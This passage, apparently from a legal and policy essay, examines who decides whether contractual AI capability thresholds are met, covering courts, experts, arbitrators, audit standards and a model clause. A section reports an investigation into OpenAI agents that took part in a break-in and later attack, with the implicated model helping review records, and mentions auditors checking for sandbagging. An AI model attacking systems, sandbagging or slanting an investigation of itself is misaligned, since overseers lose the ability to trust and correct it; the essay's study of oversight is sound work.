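| One party's board | Days | High, if the party built the system | None | Everything its own company holds | Bad faith, or unreasonableness if the contract requires reasonableness |
| Expert or panel | Weeks or months | High | Depends on who appoints them | Whatever the contract grants | Fraud, bias or answering the wrong question; in Delaware, also errors of law |
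| Arbitrators | Months to years | The parties can choose specialists | Usually good | Can order the parties to produce documents | Corruption, bias, unfair procedure or exceeding their powers |
| Court | Often years | Low, so it relies on each side's experts | Highest | Can compel documents and witnesses | Appeal, more easily on law than on facts |

### How much freedom a board has

Suppose a developer owes $50 million unless its board determines that its model can do a junior engineer's work. The board relies on one favourable test and ignores two unfavourable ones. Whether the determination is upheld depends on the standard in the contract.

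If the determination must be "reasonable", a court asks whether a sensible board could have reached it on that evidence, and it would probably fail because of the two ignored tests. If it need only be in "good faith", the court asks mainly what the directors honestly believed. In *DV Realty v. Policemen's Annuity* (2013), the Delaware Supreme Court described bad faith as a decision so unreasonable that it seems "essentially inexplicable on any ground other than bad faith". Under that definition, a board that was careless but sincere could still have acted in good faith.

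"Sole discretion" gives a board the most freedom. In *Miller v. HCP* (2018), the Delaware courts rejected a challenge to a company's quick sale without an auction, because the owners' agreement left the manner of sale to the board's sole discretion. But choosing how to sell a company is different from finding a fact. Traynor (2023), in *Jason Terrell v. Kiromic Biopharma, Inc*, cites Delaware authority that a party with discretion to determine whether a condition has occurred must do so in good faith. A board with "sole discretion" could therefore still lose if it knew its model had failed but found otherwise.

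English courts also examine how the decision-maker reached its conclusion. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), a ship's engineer disappeared at sea. His widow would receive no death benefit if, in the opinion of his employer, BP, he had caused his own death. BP concluded that he had killed himself. The UK Supreme Court ruled for the widow by three votes to two because BP did not have strong enough evidence for such a serious finding.

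### An outside opinion that one side obtained

Drafters sometimes restrain a self-interested party by requiring an outside opinion before it can act. Loews Corporation did this in 2005, when it sold part of its gas pipeline business, Boardwalk, to public investors. Loews kept a right to buy the investors out if tax policy became unfavorable to partnerships like Boardwalk. Boardwalk's general partner, which Loews controlled, could use the right only after getting a lawyer's opinion that being taxed as a partnership had lowered, or was reasonably likely to lower, the pipelines' maximum rates by enough to count as a "material adverse effect".

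In March 2018 the federal energy regulator proposed to end a tax allowance for these partnerships. Boardwalk's own staff expected little effect on rates. Loews turned to Michael Rosenwasser of the law firm Baker Botts, who had drafted the buyout right. *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP* (Traynor, 2025) describes his reasoning that a pipeline's maximum rates depend on its costs, which include the allowance, so removing the allowance must lower the rates. He ignored that rates would change only if someone brought a case before the regulator. The regulator had also not decided how to treat another large tax item, which could cancel the effect.

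A second law firm, Skadden, refused to say whether the effect was material, but advised that Loews's subsidiary could reasonably accept the Baker Botts opinion. The buyout closed on 18 July 2018 for about $1.5 billion. Hours later, the regulator announced its final policy, which had no ascertainable effect on Boardwalk's maximum rates.

In 2021 the Court of Chancery found that Baker Botts had not given its opinion in good faith, and awarded the investors about $690 million. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in 2022 because the partnership agreement protected a general partner that relied on professional advice, and this one had relied on Skadden's. The justices did not decide whether the Baker Botts opinion was valid. The trial court read the ruling to mean that nobody had breached the agreement, and dismissed the remaining claims in 2024.

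In December 2025 the Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that the general partner had breached the agreement after all. The contract required an honest opinion, and a second firm's advice that the first opinion was "acceptable" was not a substitute. The investors still could not collect damages from the general partner, but the court revived their claim that Loews had wrongfully interfered with the contract. In January 2026 it also sent back their claim that Loews had unjustly profited from the buyout (Delaware Supreme Court's *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP* (2026)). In February 2026, seven and a half years after the buyout, Loews reported that both claims were pending.

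The dissenting justices agreed that the opinion had to be honest, but they thought the trial judge had substituted his own reading of the contract for the lawyers' and then treated the difference as bad faith. This is a serious concern for AI thresholds, because an honest evaluator may hold a minority view of what a test proves. But the majority had other evidence of bad faith, including the trial judge's finding that Rosenwasser was not a credible witness and a Baker Botts partner's notes that read "no effect–screw min", which the majority accepted could mean "screw minority".

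A developer could recreate Boardwalk's problem by choosing an evaluator and telling it to assume that success on a benchmark carries over to ordinary work. To prevent this, a contract can make the parties choose the evaluator together, require the evaluator to list its assumptions, and let both sides comment on a draft. Even a jointly chosen evaluator may come under pressure. *Delaware Chancery Narrows Real Estate Valuation Suit* (Rutz, 2026) reports a case going ahead on allegations that a company's managing member improperly influenced an independent appraisal.

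### Experts and arbitrators in Delaware

Delaware courts treat expert determination and arbitration as different procedures. In *Penton v. Informa* (2018), the buyer and seller of a company disagreed about $40 million of tax deductions. They agreed on the accounting firm, the individual accountants and the question to be decided, but not on whether the accountants could consider documents from the negotiations. Arbitrators could have decided whether to consider the documents. But because the contract in substance made the accounting firm an expert and "not an arbitrator," Vice Chancellor Laster interpreted the contract himself and held that the firm could not consider them.

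Experts can also work less formally than arbitrators. Laster cites a 1910 case in which appraisers valuing Omaha's waterworks inspected the company's books without anyone from the city present. That would have been misconduct in an arbitration, but the US Supreme Court upheld the valuation because the parties had chosen engineers who could inform themselves in their own way. An AI expert could examine a secret model without showing it to the other company, which makes this procedure attractive to developers.

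An expert's findings of fact are usually final, but Delaware courts review an expert's legal conclusions afresh. In three agreements, Kiromic, a drug company, granted Jason Terrell options on about 1.5 million shares. It later argued that the third agreement had cancelled the first two, which would have left him with options on only 14,285 shares after the company consolidated its stock. The third agreement made a board committee's interpretation "final and binding". The committee ruled for the company without giving reasons, and the trial court dismissed Terrell's case.

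The Delaware Supreme Court agreed that the committee could interpret the agreement first, but told the trial court to interpret it independently. Traynor rejected Kiromic's argument that no court could review the committee's decision, because without review conflicted directors could favour their company even in bad faith. If Delaware law applied to a clause like the one OpenAI used in 2019, a court could therefore defer to the board on how well a system performed, but would have to decide for itself what "most economically valuable work" meant.

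A larger claim does not give an expert more authority. In *Chicago Bridge v. Westinghouse* (2017), Westinghouse claimed more than $2 billion after buying a nuclear construction business, mainly alleging that the seller's past accounting had broken the rules. It wanted an independent auditor to decide this as part of a price adjustment. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to allow this. The auditor was to act as an expert, had 30 days, and could use only the parties' written submissions, a procedure suited to a few narrow disputes.

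### When the definition goes back to court

Parties who appoint an expert to avoid litigation can still end up in court if their dispute is about law rather than facts. After buying a business from Webata, 1WorldSync calculated the recurring revenue on which part of the price depended. Webata objected that 1WorldSync had left out revenue that the contract's definition included. 1WorldSync argued that this was a calculation for the accountants to decide. According to Mondaq's *Calculation or Interpretation*, the Delaware Superior Court held that the dispute was about the definition and belonged in court.

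An AI expert could face the same problem with the word "system". In the earnout example, the developer's two specialised models each average 65 percent on a test, but together they reach 90 percent if a customer sends every question to the right one. An expert can verify these scores, but if the contract ends a licence when the developer's "system" scores 70 percent, a court may have to decide whether the two models count as one system. That may leave the licence in doubt for years, even though the expert will finish in weeks.

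Parties also litigate over whether they chose expert determination or arbitration. Wachtell Lipton (2026) describes an August ruling, *Georgia Security v. NewCBN*, in which the contract called an accountant's decision an "arbitration award". The Court of Chancery still treated the accountant as an expert and kept the legal questions for itself. *Delaware Supreme Court Guidance on ADR Provisions to Resolve Earnout Disputes* (Weinstein, Richter and colleagues, 2026) explains *Fortis v. Stillfront*, a February decision in which the contract sent disputes over the "calculation" of an earnout to accountants. The Delaware Supreme Court read this as arbitration, so the accountants could also decide whether the buyer had acted in bad faith.

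Parties who want a final answer on the meaning of a threshold should choose arbitration and say so plainly in the contract. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, American courts can set aside an award for corruption, evident bias or because the arbitrators exceeded their powers, but generally not for an ordinary mistake of law. In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that parties cannot add to the Act's grounds by contract. Parties who use an expert instead have more freedom to set the grounds for review. In a dispute described in Stradley Ronon's *Expertly Avoiding Arbitration Pitfalls in M&A*, for example, the contract allowed review of the accountant's decision only for "manifest error".

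### Experts and certificates in England

When English courts review an expert's decision, they first look at what question the parties asked the expert to answer. In *Jones v Sherwood* (1992), part of the price of a company depended on its sales, and independent accountants set the figure without giving reasons. The Court of Appeal refused to reopen it. An honest expert's decision binds the parties even if it is badly made, unless the expert answered the wrong question, for example by valuing shares in the wrong company.

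An expert who uses a better method than the one named in the contract can be treated as having answered the wrong question. In *Veba Oil v Petrotrade* (2001), the contract named a method for measuring the density of a cargo of oil, but the inspectors used a newer and more accurate one. The Court of Appeal held that their finding did not bind the parties. An AI expert who runs an improved version of the test named in a contract takes the same risk, even if every specialist would prefer the new version.

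*Veba* also explains "manifest error" as a blunder so obvious that it leaves no room for disagreement. A tester who reports 48 correct answers out of 60 as 84 percent instead of 80 has made a manifest error, but one who chose a debatable prompt probably has not. In *Barclays v Nylon Capital* (2011), the Court of Appeal said that courts make the final decision on whether a dispute falls within an expert's authority.

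A certificate that a contract calls "conclusive" may still be open to challenge later. Blacks, an outdoor clothing retailer, rented a shop in Liverpool under leases that let the landlord certify the annual service charge. The certificate was conclusive unless it contained "manifest or mathematical error or fraud" (UK Supreme Court, 2023). Blacks refused to pay, arguing that the charge included costs the leases did not cover. By four votes to one, the Supreme Court adopted what Rowan (2023), in *An Inconclusive Account*, calls "pay now, argue later". Blacks had to pay the certified sum but could then sue to recover anything it had not owed.

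This arrangement would work well for a disputed AI payment, provided the recipient could afford a refund, but badly for access to technology. If a developer hands over its confidential research methods while the parties argue, the other company will still know them even if the developer later wins.

### A standing committee for credit events

Credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against a borrower's failure to pay its debts, offer a model of a permanent panel. A swap pays out after a "credit event", such as a bankruptcy, a missed payment or certain forced changes to a debt. Thousands of contracts may depend on the same borrower, so in 2009 the industry's trade body, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), set up regional Determinations Committees to decide for all of them whether a credit event has occurred.

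As originally designed, each committee had 15 voting members, ten from dealers (mainly large banks) and five from investment firms. Deciding whether a credit event had occurred required 80 percent of the votes, or 12 of 15, so the ten dealers needed at least two investors to join them even if they all agreed. If neither side reached 12, the question went to three outside reviewers. If the committee had been close to the required majority, all three reviewers had to agree to overturn its preferred answer.

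The Greek debt crisis produced the best-known controversy. In early 2012 Greece asked private investors to exchange their bonds for new ones, giving up more than half of the face value. On 1 March the European committee unanimously found that no credit event had occurred, because the definition required a change that bound all holders of a debt and investors could still refuse. Critics asked what use the swaps were if they didn't pay out after losses like these. On 9 March Greece used new legal powers to impose the exchange on those who had refused, and the committee unanimously found a credit event the same day.

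Both decisions followed the definition, but the members' own firms could gain or lose from them. A firm could vote even if it held swaps on the borrower, and the committees published their votes more consistently than their full reasons. Defenders answer that the people who understand these contracts are mostly those who trade them, and that the 80 percent rule makes it hard for one interest to prevail. Outsiders could not see each firm's full position, so they can't tell from the unanimous votes on Greece whether self-interest played a part.

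A similar committee could suit AI if many contracts used one shared definition. Its published decisions would give later parties precedents, which a confidential panel cannot provide. However, evidence would be harder to obtain than it was for Greece's public use of its legal powers, because an unreleased model's abilities are known mainly to its developer.

### What an AI panel's terms must settle

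The terms that OpenAI published in October 2025 provided for an "independent expert panel" to verify a declaration of AGI, but gave few other details about the panel. They did not specify whether its members would act as experts or arbitrators. Since the panel had only one technical question to decide, a Delaware court might well have treated the members as experts and decided the meaning of "AGI" itself.

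The published terms also tied different provisions to different moments. Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted "until" AGI, the limits on its computing power applied until OpenAI declared AGI, and the revenue share ran until the panel verified it. If the panel had taken nine months and then rejected the declaration, the companies could have disputed which rights had changed in the meantime. The published terms did not settle this, though the signed agreement may have.

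If each company picks one panel member and those two pick a chair, the chair will often decide the case, so the contract needs an outside body to choose the chair if the two members cannot agree. Naming a pool of candidates at signing helps, because neither company yet knows which candidates' views will favour it. The pool will need replacements as people change jobs.

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in such a small field. Many people qualified to assess a leading model have worked for a major developer, own shares in one or depend on one for research funding, so banning every connection might leave nobody suitable. The contract could instead exclude anyone with a current financial interest in either company or a close competitor, require disclosure of past connections, and let each company reject a fixed number of candidates. It should also specify whether a public prediction about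 AGI disqualifies someone, since many people in the field have made one.

The panel needs access to the exact model OpenAI declared to be AGI and enough computing power to run its own tests. It also needs records of failed tests, because a company trying to prove a capability will present its successes. Panel members can examine these records under a duty of confidentiality, without passing them to Microsoft. If OpenAI refuses access, the contract can treat the declaration as withdrawn.

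A deadline of, say, 90 days would stop the panel from taking too long. Paying the disputed revenue share into a separate account from the date of the declaration would remove Microsoft's incentive to delay, and the panel's decision would determine who received the money.

Written reasons let the losing company check whether the panel answered the right question, but also give it more material for a challenge. Companies that care most about finality may prefer a decision without reasons, as in *Jones v Sherwood*. When billions are at stake, a short explanation of the definition, the tests and the result is probably worth the risk of a challenge, with technical secrets kept in a confidential appendix.

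The panel's voting rule can determine the outcome regardless of a model's test results. Suppose OpenAI and Microsoft each appoint two members of a five-person panel, and verification requires 80 percent, or four votes. Either company's appointees can then block it. If a deadlock means that AGI remains unverified, Microsoft's appointees can keep the revenue share going indefinitely. A simple majority avoids this but gives the fifth member the deciding vote when the two companies' appointees disagree. The companies also need to settle how soon OpenAI can declare AGI again after a failed declaration.

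Finally, if the companies pay the panel a fixed fee in equal shares, its members have no reason to favour either company or prolong the work, whereas a daily rate rewards delay. The companies should budget separately for computing, or the panel may have to choose its tests based on what it can afford.

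## What an auditor needs before giving an opinion

An expert panel usually starts work after two companies disagree, but investors, customers and regulators may want to know earlier whether a developer's statements about its models are reliable. They can rarely inspect the models themselves. Accountants have detailed rules for this kind of work, including when an auditor must turn it down.

### How assurance works

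Assurance is work that gives people justified confidence in a statement someone else is responsible for. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), contains the main international rules for assurance on subjects other than financial accounts. An assurance job has at least three parties: the party responsible for the subject, the auditor, and the people who will rely on the auditor's report.

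A developer might tell a customer that its model passes fewer than half of the tasks in set T under protocol P. The subject of the audit is the model's performance. The criteria, meaning the standards by which the auditor judges that performance, are the tasks, the protocol and the 50 percent line. The evidence might include test logs, interviews with the testers and a rerun of some tasks. The auditor then concludes in writing whether the statement contains a material error.

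An auditor giving reasonable assurance does enough work to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, and gives an opinion that the statement is correct. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only whether anything suggested that the statement was wrong. Readers can easily mistake a report that the auditor found no problems for confirmation that there are none.

An auditor who can't get enough evidence for reasonable assurance is not allowed to switch to limited assurance for that reason. A developer therefore cannot get a lighter review by withholding failed test runs. If the missing evidence is serious enough, the auditor must either resign or decline to give a conclusion.

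The parties can also choose agreed-upon procedures, which the IAASB does not count as assurance. The parties give the auditor a list of steps, and the auditor reports the findings without an opinion. For example, the auditor might report, "We reran 40 of the 200 tasks and got the developer's result on 38." The customer must then decide whether the two mismatches matter. This can work well between companies with their own engineers, but it is less useful to the public.

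### Two wordings under the auditor's tests

Auditors may accept an assurance job only if the criteria are suitable. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. In the United States, *AT Section 101*, a standard of the federal audit regulator PCAOB, has a similar list but uses "measurability" for reliability and "objectivity" for neutrality, and omits understandability. The American Institute of CPAs based its current standards on the IAASB's ISAE 3000, according to the Journal of Accountancy, and proposed revisions in February 2026.

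The table applies the tests to two possible thresholds for biological weapons. "Uplift" means help beyond what a person could get elsewhere, and task set T consists of written questions about laboratory work.

| Test | "Meaningfully uplifts a novice" | "Passes 50 percent of task set T under protocol P" |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: does the result help readers decide? | Yes, it describes the danger itself | Only if good answers on T go with practical help |
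| Completeness: does anything important fall outside it? | It leaves out how much help, for whom and compared with what | It covers the score but may leave out hands-on skills |
| Reliability: would competent auditors get similar results? | No | Yes, if P fixes the test setup, attempts and grading |
| Neutrality: is it free from bias? | Doubtful, if the developer interprets it after seeing the results | Yes, unless the developer chose T because its model does badly on it |
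| Understandability: will readers understand the result? | They may each understand something different | Specialists will, but others may take the score for a measure of danger |

The uplift wording fails the PCAOB's standard, which tells auditors not to accept criteria "so subjective or vague" that they cannot ordinarily get reasonably consistent measurements. The same rule applies to lighter reviews. Anthropic itself has had trouble with such wording. Anterola and colleagues quote its admission, in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card, that it is "hard to be confident" whether a model passes its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Two audit firms would be unlikely to apply the wording more reliably.

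The score is much easier to audit, but it may not measure the relevant risk. Experts average about 22 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical know-how, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores about 52 percent. If a threshold were set at 50 percent, two auditors could readily agree that GPT-5.5 had crossed it. Yet OpenAI judged the model's biological uplift to be modest, while keeping a precautionary High classification. Someone trying to make a weapon also needs materials and laboratory skill, which a written test does not measure.

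An auditor can deal with this by giving a narrower opinion. The IAASB allows a report on one aspect of a subject if the criteria suit that aspect, though the auditor may need to make clear that the report doesn't cover the rest. The opinion would then cover the model's score on T, and nobody should publish it under the heading "biological risk".

More than one criterion for the same subject can pass the tests. In a PCAOB example, one company measures customer satisfaction by whether it resolves every complaint, while another counts repeat purchases over three months. An auditor could accept either, so the people who will rely on the report should help choose the criterion.

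### Turning company wording into common minimums

Even auditable thresholds are hard to compare if every company writes its own. In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues proposed common minimums that outsiders could check. For deliberate misuse, they calculate expected harm for each kind of attack:

Expected yearly harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The harm due to AI is the total with the model minus the total without it.

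For ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimate assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, a 50 percent success rate and $4 million of harm per success, for a total of $100 billion. It also assumes that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add 5,000 attempts, of which 60 percent would succeed, causing another $12 billion of harm. Across ten kinds of attack, the estimated added harm is about $68 billion a year if anyone can use the model through a public interface.

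The 60 percent comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 attempts. When Anterola and colleagues multiplied separate success rates for each phase of such an attack, they got 8.4 percent, which would reduce the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. They acknowledge the conflict but do not resolve it.

The $500 billion estimate of total yearly cybercrime damage comes from other researchers, who give a 90 percent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues assumed most of the other inputs, including how the $500 billion divides among the ten kinds of attack, how many attempts AI would add, most of the success rates, and how much each way of releasing a model limits access to it. They also assumed that AI gives defenders no help.

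The dollar total is a poor measure of advanced hacking ability. On these assumptions, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add nearly $50 billion of harm, mostly through phishing, fraud and other common attacks. That is about fifty times the $1 billion reference point that Anterola and colleagues take from SB 53, though the law's figure applies to a single incident and theirs to a year of losses.

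The calculation is more useful for showing what an auditor should ask about access. To get below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what a public release gives them. To check that, an auditor would need figures on stolen accounts, failed identity checks and successful attempts to bypass the model's refusals. These figures may not be public.

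The proposed cyber minimum does not depend on the dollar estimate. A model crosses it by completing the whole simulated attack in a number of attempts fixed beforehand, using at most 100 million tokens per attempt. By this standard, GPT-5.5, which succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview would both have needed stronger safeguards in April 2026. Only OpenAI had its own cyber threshold at the time.

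Anterola and colleagues require the lower confidence limit on the success rate to be above zero, a rule meant to stop one lucky success from deciding the result. But with their statistical method, the limit is above zero after any success, so one is still enough. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would meet this requirement in about 40 percent of ten-attempt tests and 92 percent of fifty-attempt tests. Two auditors could apply the rule consistently, but whoever sets the number of attempts has a lot of influence over the result.

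Anterola and colleagues decided that the evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support a number. Researchers can compare estimates of cyberattacks with breach reports, but they have almost no record of sophisticated biological attacks to use in the same way. Most tests cover knowledge and planning rather than the physical work. Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest to covering the whole process, but outsiders cannot repeat them. In those trials, the measured benefit of using Claude rose from 1.82 times to 1.97 times between two versions, and the next version seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the changes may be noise.

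### A speed limit test for AI research

For automated AI research, the proposed threshold is progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. OpenAI's threshold involves fivefold speed for "several months", while Anthropic's involves double speed, which Anterola and colleagues measure over a year. If "several" means three, both produce twelve extra months of progress, since three months at five times the normal speed gives fifteen months of progress and a year at double speed gives twenty-four.

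Mythos Preview did not cross this threshold. It scored 161 on Anthropic's internal capability index, 16 points more than a model released 134 days earlier, or about 44 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast. That is well below five times but above the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. However, Anthropic also asks whether automation plausibly caused the change.

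This result depends partly on Anterola and colleagues' decisions to read "several months" as three, draw the earlier trend from just two models, and take the scores from a chart. Their test also measures how fast a developer progresses but not why, and a developer might progress faster because it bought more chips. They answer that faster progress can justify more safeguards whatever caused it. That is reasonable for a safety rule, but it would not settle a dispute over a contract that depends on AI doing the research.

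### How much access is enough

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Usual length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an interface, with some internal information | Obvious dangers and failures in that system |
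| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the systems' internal workings, samples of training and testing logs, and staff across the company | Mistakes in the company's tests and practices, but not reliably fraud |
| AAL-3 | Years | All models, training data, and internal communications about safety | Subtler errors and some deliberate deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and facilities, including through short-notice inspections | Any significant deception |

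Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. AAL-1 relies so heavily on what the company tells the auditor that some professions would not call it an audit. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns some of the developer's tests, looks for sandbagging and checks that the tested model is the one customers use. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought the top two levels were not yet feasible but might become so in 2027 with enough investment.

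A higher audit level does not make up for bad criteria. An auditor with years of access to every model could describe in detail how each one helps novices and still have no way to decide whether the help is "meaningful" if the criteria don't define that word.

To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit firms and developers. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a friendly auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want to find ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

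One proposal would let auditors choose their own measures, so that developers cannot limit audits to tests that suit them. That is sensible for a safety review, but the parties to a contract have usually agreed on a test, and if an auditor replaces it, the result may not bind anyone. Audit conclusions should also expire when the system changes, since a new tool or a looser filter can make an earlier opinion misleading.

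### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited outside investigators to examine how its agents had behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged and about 1,300 records of actions, including the agents' unedited reasoning. They also questioned nine researchers.

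The investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. They could request data from OpenAI's systems but could not search those systems themselves. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, on topics such as the agents' instructions, reasoning and cooperation. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's planned repairs and the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The questions also did not include whether a model had reached the Critical level.

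OpenAI first supplied about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out the limits of this sample, and OpenAI later provided 1,196 records from a broader search. To check for gaps, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agents that had sent them. It concluded that the records covered agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the message board. Financial auditors check for gaps in a similar way, by tracing a sample of deliveries to the sales ledger.

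The investigators had so much material that they had to rely on AI agents to read most of it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. METR found no sign that Sol lied in its analysis but was not confident that METR would have noticed a lie.

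OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They also disclosed that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their decisions about the text. Investigators who depend on invitations will always have this problem, however honest they are, but a legal right of access would largely remove it.

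The investigation gave the public facts that would have been less credible coming from OpenAI alone. But it was an inquiry into what happened, not an assurance engagement with fixed criteria. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including of how training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

### The outside reviews that developers must get

California's SB 53 does not require an audit. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so, unless it had committed to more in its framework.

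The EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk but lets them do so internally. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice also commit to independent outside evaluations, with exceptions such as when the developer shows that a model is as safe as one already assessed or cannot find a qualified evaluator. The European Commission can also appoint experts to evaluate a model.

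Company policies give the developer more discretion. Anthropic's current policy requires outside review of its risk reports in some circumstances. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for independent capability testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. None of these rules imposes a general duty to obtain reasonable assurance on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

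### Procedure, result and threshold

An auditor may be asked whether the developer followed the test procedure, whether the result is correct, or whether the model crossed the threshold, and the answers can differ. Suppose a developer tests its model on the 200 tasks in T and reports 96 passes, or 48 percent.

To check the procedure, the auditor compares the test logs with protocol P and finds that the developer used the right model, prompts and grading software. An agreed-upon procedures engagement would be enough for this. To check the result, the auditor has specialists regrade the answers. They find that the software wrongly rejected eight correct answers, so the model actually passed 104 tasks, or 52 percent, and the developer's result was wrong even though it followed the procedure.

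Whether the model crossed a 50 percent threshold depends on how the contract defines a "pass". The model crossed it if a pass means a correct answer, but missed it if a pass means whatever the named software accepts. Because this is a dispute about wording, the auditor should report both figures and leave the choice to whoever has the power to interpret the contract. If the threshold were "meaningfully uplifts a novice", the auditor could not tell from either figure whether the model had crossed it.

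SB 53 obliges developers to follow their own frameworks, so the question it raises is mostly whether they followed procedure. A developer could follow every step of a weak framework and receive a clean audit report even though it had wrongly classified a dangerous model as safe. A customer or regulator that wants to know more than whether the developer followed its framework has to have the additional questions included in the auditor's written terms, with a separate conclusion required on each.

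## Drafting a threshold from these parts

Testers, auditors and arbitrators all have to work from the words in the document, so the drafters must decide how much to settle in advance. Economists describe this as a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule because drivers know what it requires before they set off, while "drive carefully" is a standard because a court decides much of what it requires after an accident. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) shows that a rule takes more work to write and a standard takes more work to apply, so a rule is the better choice when it will govern the same kind of conduct many times.

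*Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2006) argues that parties can spend more on drafting to save on litigation, or the reverse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a test protocol costs $2 million to design and a short definition costs $100,000, while a dispute costs $1 million under the protocol and $6 million under the definition. The protocol adds $1.9 million in drafting costs and saves $5 million per dispute, so it is cheaper if the chance of a dispute is above 38 percent. But if tests expire and the parties must design a new protocol every year for five years, the extra drafting cost is $9.9 million. The protocol then pays for itself only if there are at least two disputes, and a contract with one threshold will rarely produce more than one.

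Scott and Triantis recommend a precise term when the parties know something at signing that a court could not easily learn later, and a vague term when the best measure depends on how events turn out, as it usually does for AI.

A court's hindsight is useful if the uncertainty is resolved before a party has to perform, but it can do harm if the party had to act before then. A developer that owes money after a threshold is crossed can wait to see which tests are credible, but one deciding how to secure a model before training it needs a more precise signal because it has to act immediately.

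High stakes are a reason to keep a threshold somewhat vague, because they increase the temptation to work only on the number being measured, as a teacher paid by test scores might. Scott and Triantis, borrowing an example from the economist Canice Prendergast, note that baseball teams seldom pay players per home run. Teams more often tie bonuses to honours such as Most Valuable Player, for which experts weigh the whole performance. Vagueness can also discourage weak lawsuits, as Choi and Triantis argue about merger clauses.

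### Three designs

Suppose an investor funds a developer, which promises to pay $50 million once its AI can do a junior software engineer's work. The developer would rather pay late. The drafters could use a proxy alone ("when its model scores 60 percent on test T") or a faithful definition alone ("when its AI can do the work of a junior software engineer"). They could also combine the two, so that the definition governs, the score creates a rebuttable presumption that the definition is met, and a named decider settles any remaining dispute.

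A proxy alone is easy to apply, but judges tend to assume that parties who listed specific things meant to exclude everything else. Scott and Triantis cite a Virginia case in which a list of "any horse, mule, cattle, hog, sheep, or goat" did not cover turkeys. A judge who finds only a test score in the contract is unlikely to add a general duty to pay for equivalent ability.

If a threshold contains only a definition, the court has to find its own measure. In *Bloor v. Falstaff* (1978), the brewer Falstaff had bought another brewer's beer business and promised its "best efforts" to keep sales high. The judge compared its sales with those of two similar brewers. A court judging a leading AI developer would struggle to find two similar companies.

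Builders and property owners have long used the combined design. Many construction contracts make the final payment due when the architect certifies the work. The certificate creates a presumption that the builder has substantially performed, and the owner can rebut that presumption with evidence of fraud, bias or mistake.

*International Harvester v. Calvin* (1977), a Florida case, shows how the burden can shift between the parties. A truck manufacturer ended a dealer's franchise for failing to win a reasonable share of the local market. The court presumed that the termination was justified once the manufacturer swore to the shortfall and showed that it had given notice. The dealer then had to prove that it had complied, or produce evidence of an ulterior motive. It offered evidence that the manufacturer was punishing it for protesting a planned rival dealership, which shifted the burden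 back to the manufacturer. An AI contract could follow the same steps, with a test score in place of the sworn statement.

Scott and Triantis found no direct authority on whether American courts enforce contract terms about the burden of proof, but they expect courts to enforce reasonable ones. One database held 134 indemnity contracts in which companies used such a term to raise the standard of proof to "clear and convincing" evidence.

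### A model clause

The following clause illustrates the combined design. A real contract would need the schedules the clause mentions and advice on the governing law.

1. Purpose. Developer pays Investor $50 million when Developer's AI can replace a junior software engineer's labour.
2. Definition. A System meets the Threshold if, with no more supervision than a junior engineer needs, it can complete most of the Schedule A work, measured in engineer-hours. This definition governs.
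3. System. "System" means any model, or combination of models and tools, that Developer controls, released or not.
4. Testing. Every January and July, Tester runs Developer's strongest System on 400 unseen Schedule B tasks, using the best setup Developer uses or sells. Developer discloses every run.
5. Decision rule. A score of 60 percent or more creates a presumption that the System meets the Threshold; a score below 40 percent, that it does not. Either party may rebut a presumption on the balance of probabilities. Without a presumption, Investor bears the burden.
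6. Avoidance. Developer must do nothing with a purpose of avoiding the Threshold, including, without limitation, delaying, dividing, hiding or weakening a System. If Developer withholds a System or a result, the arbitrators presume that the System meets the Threshold.
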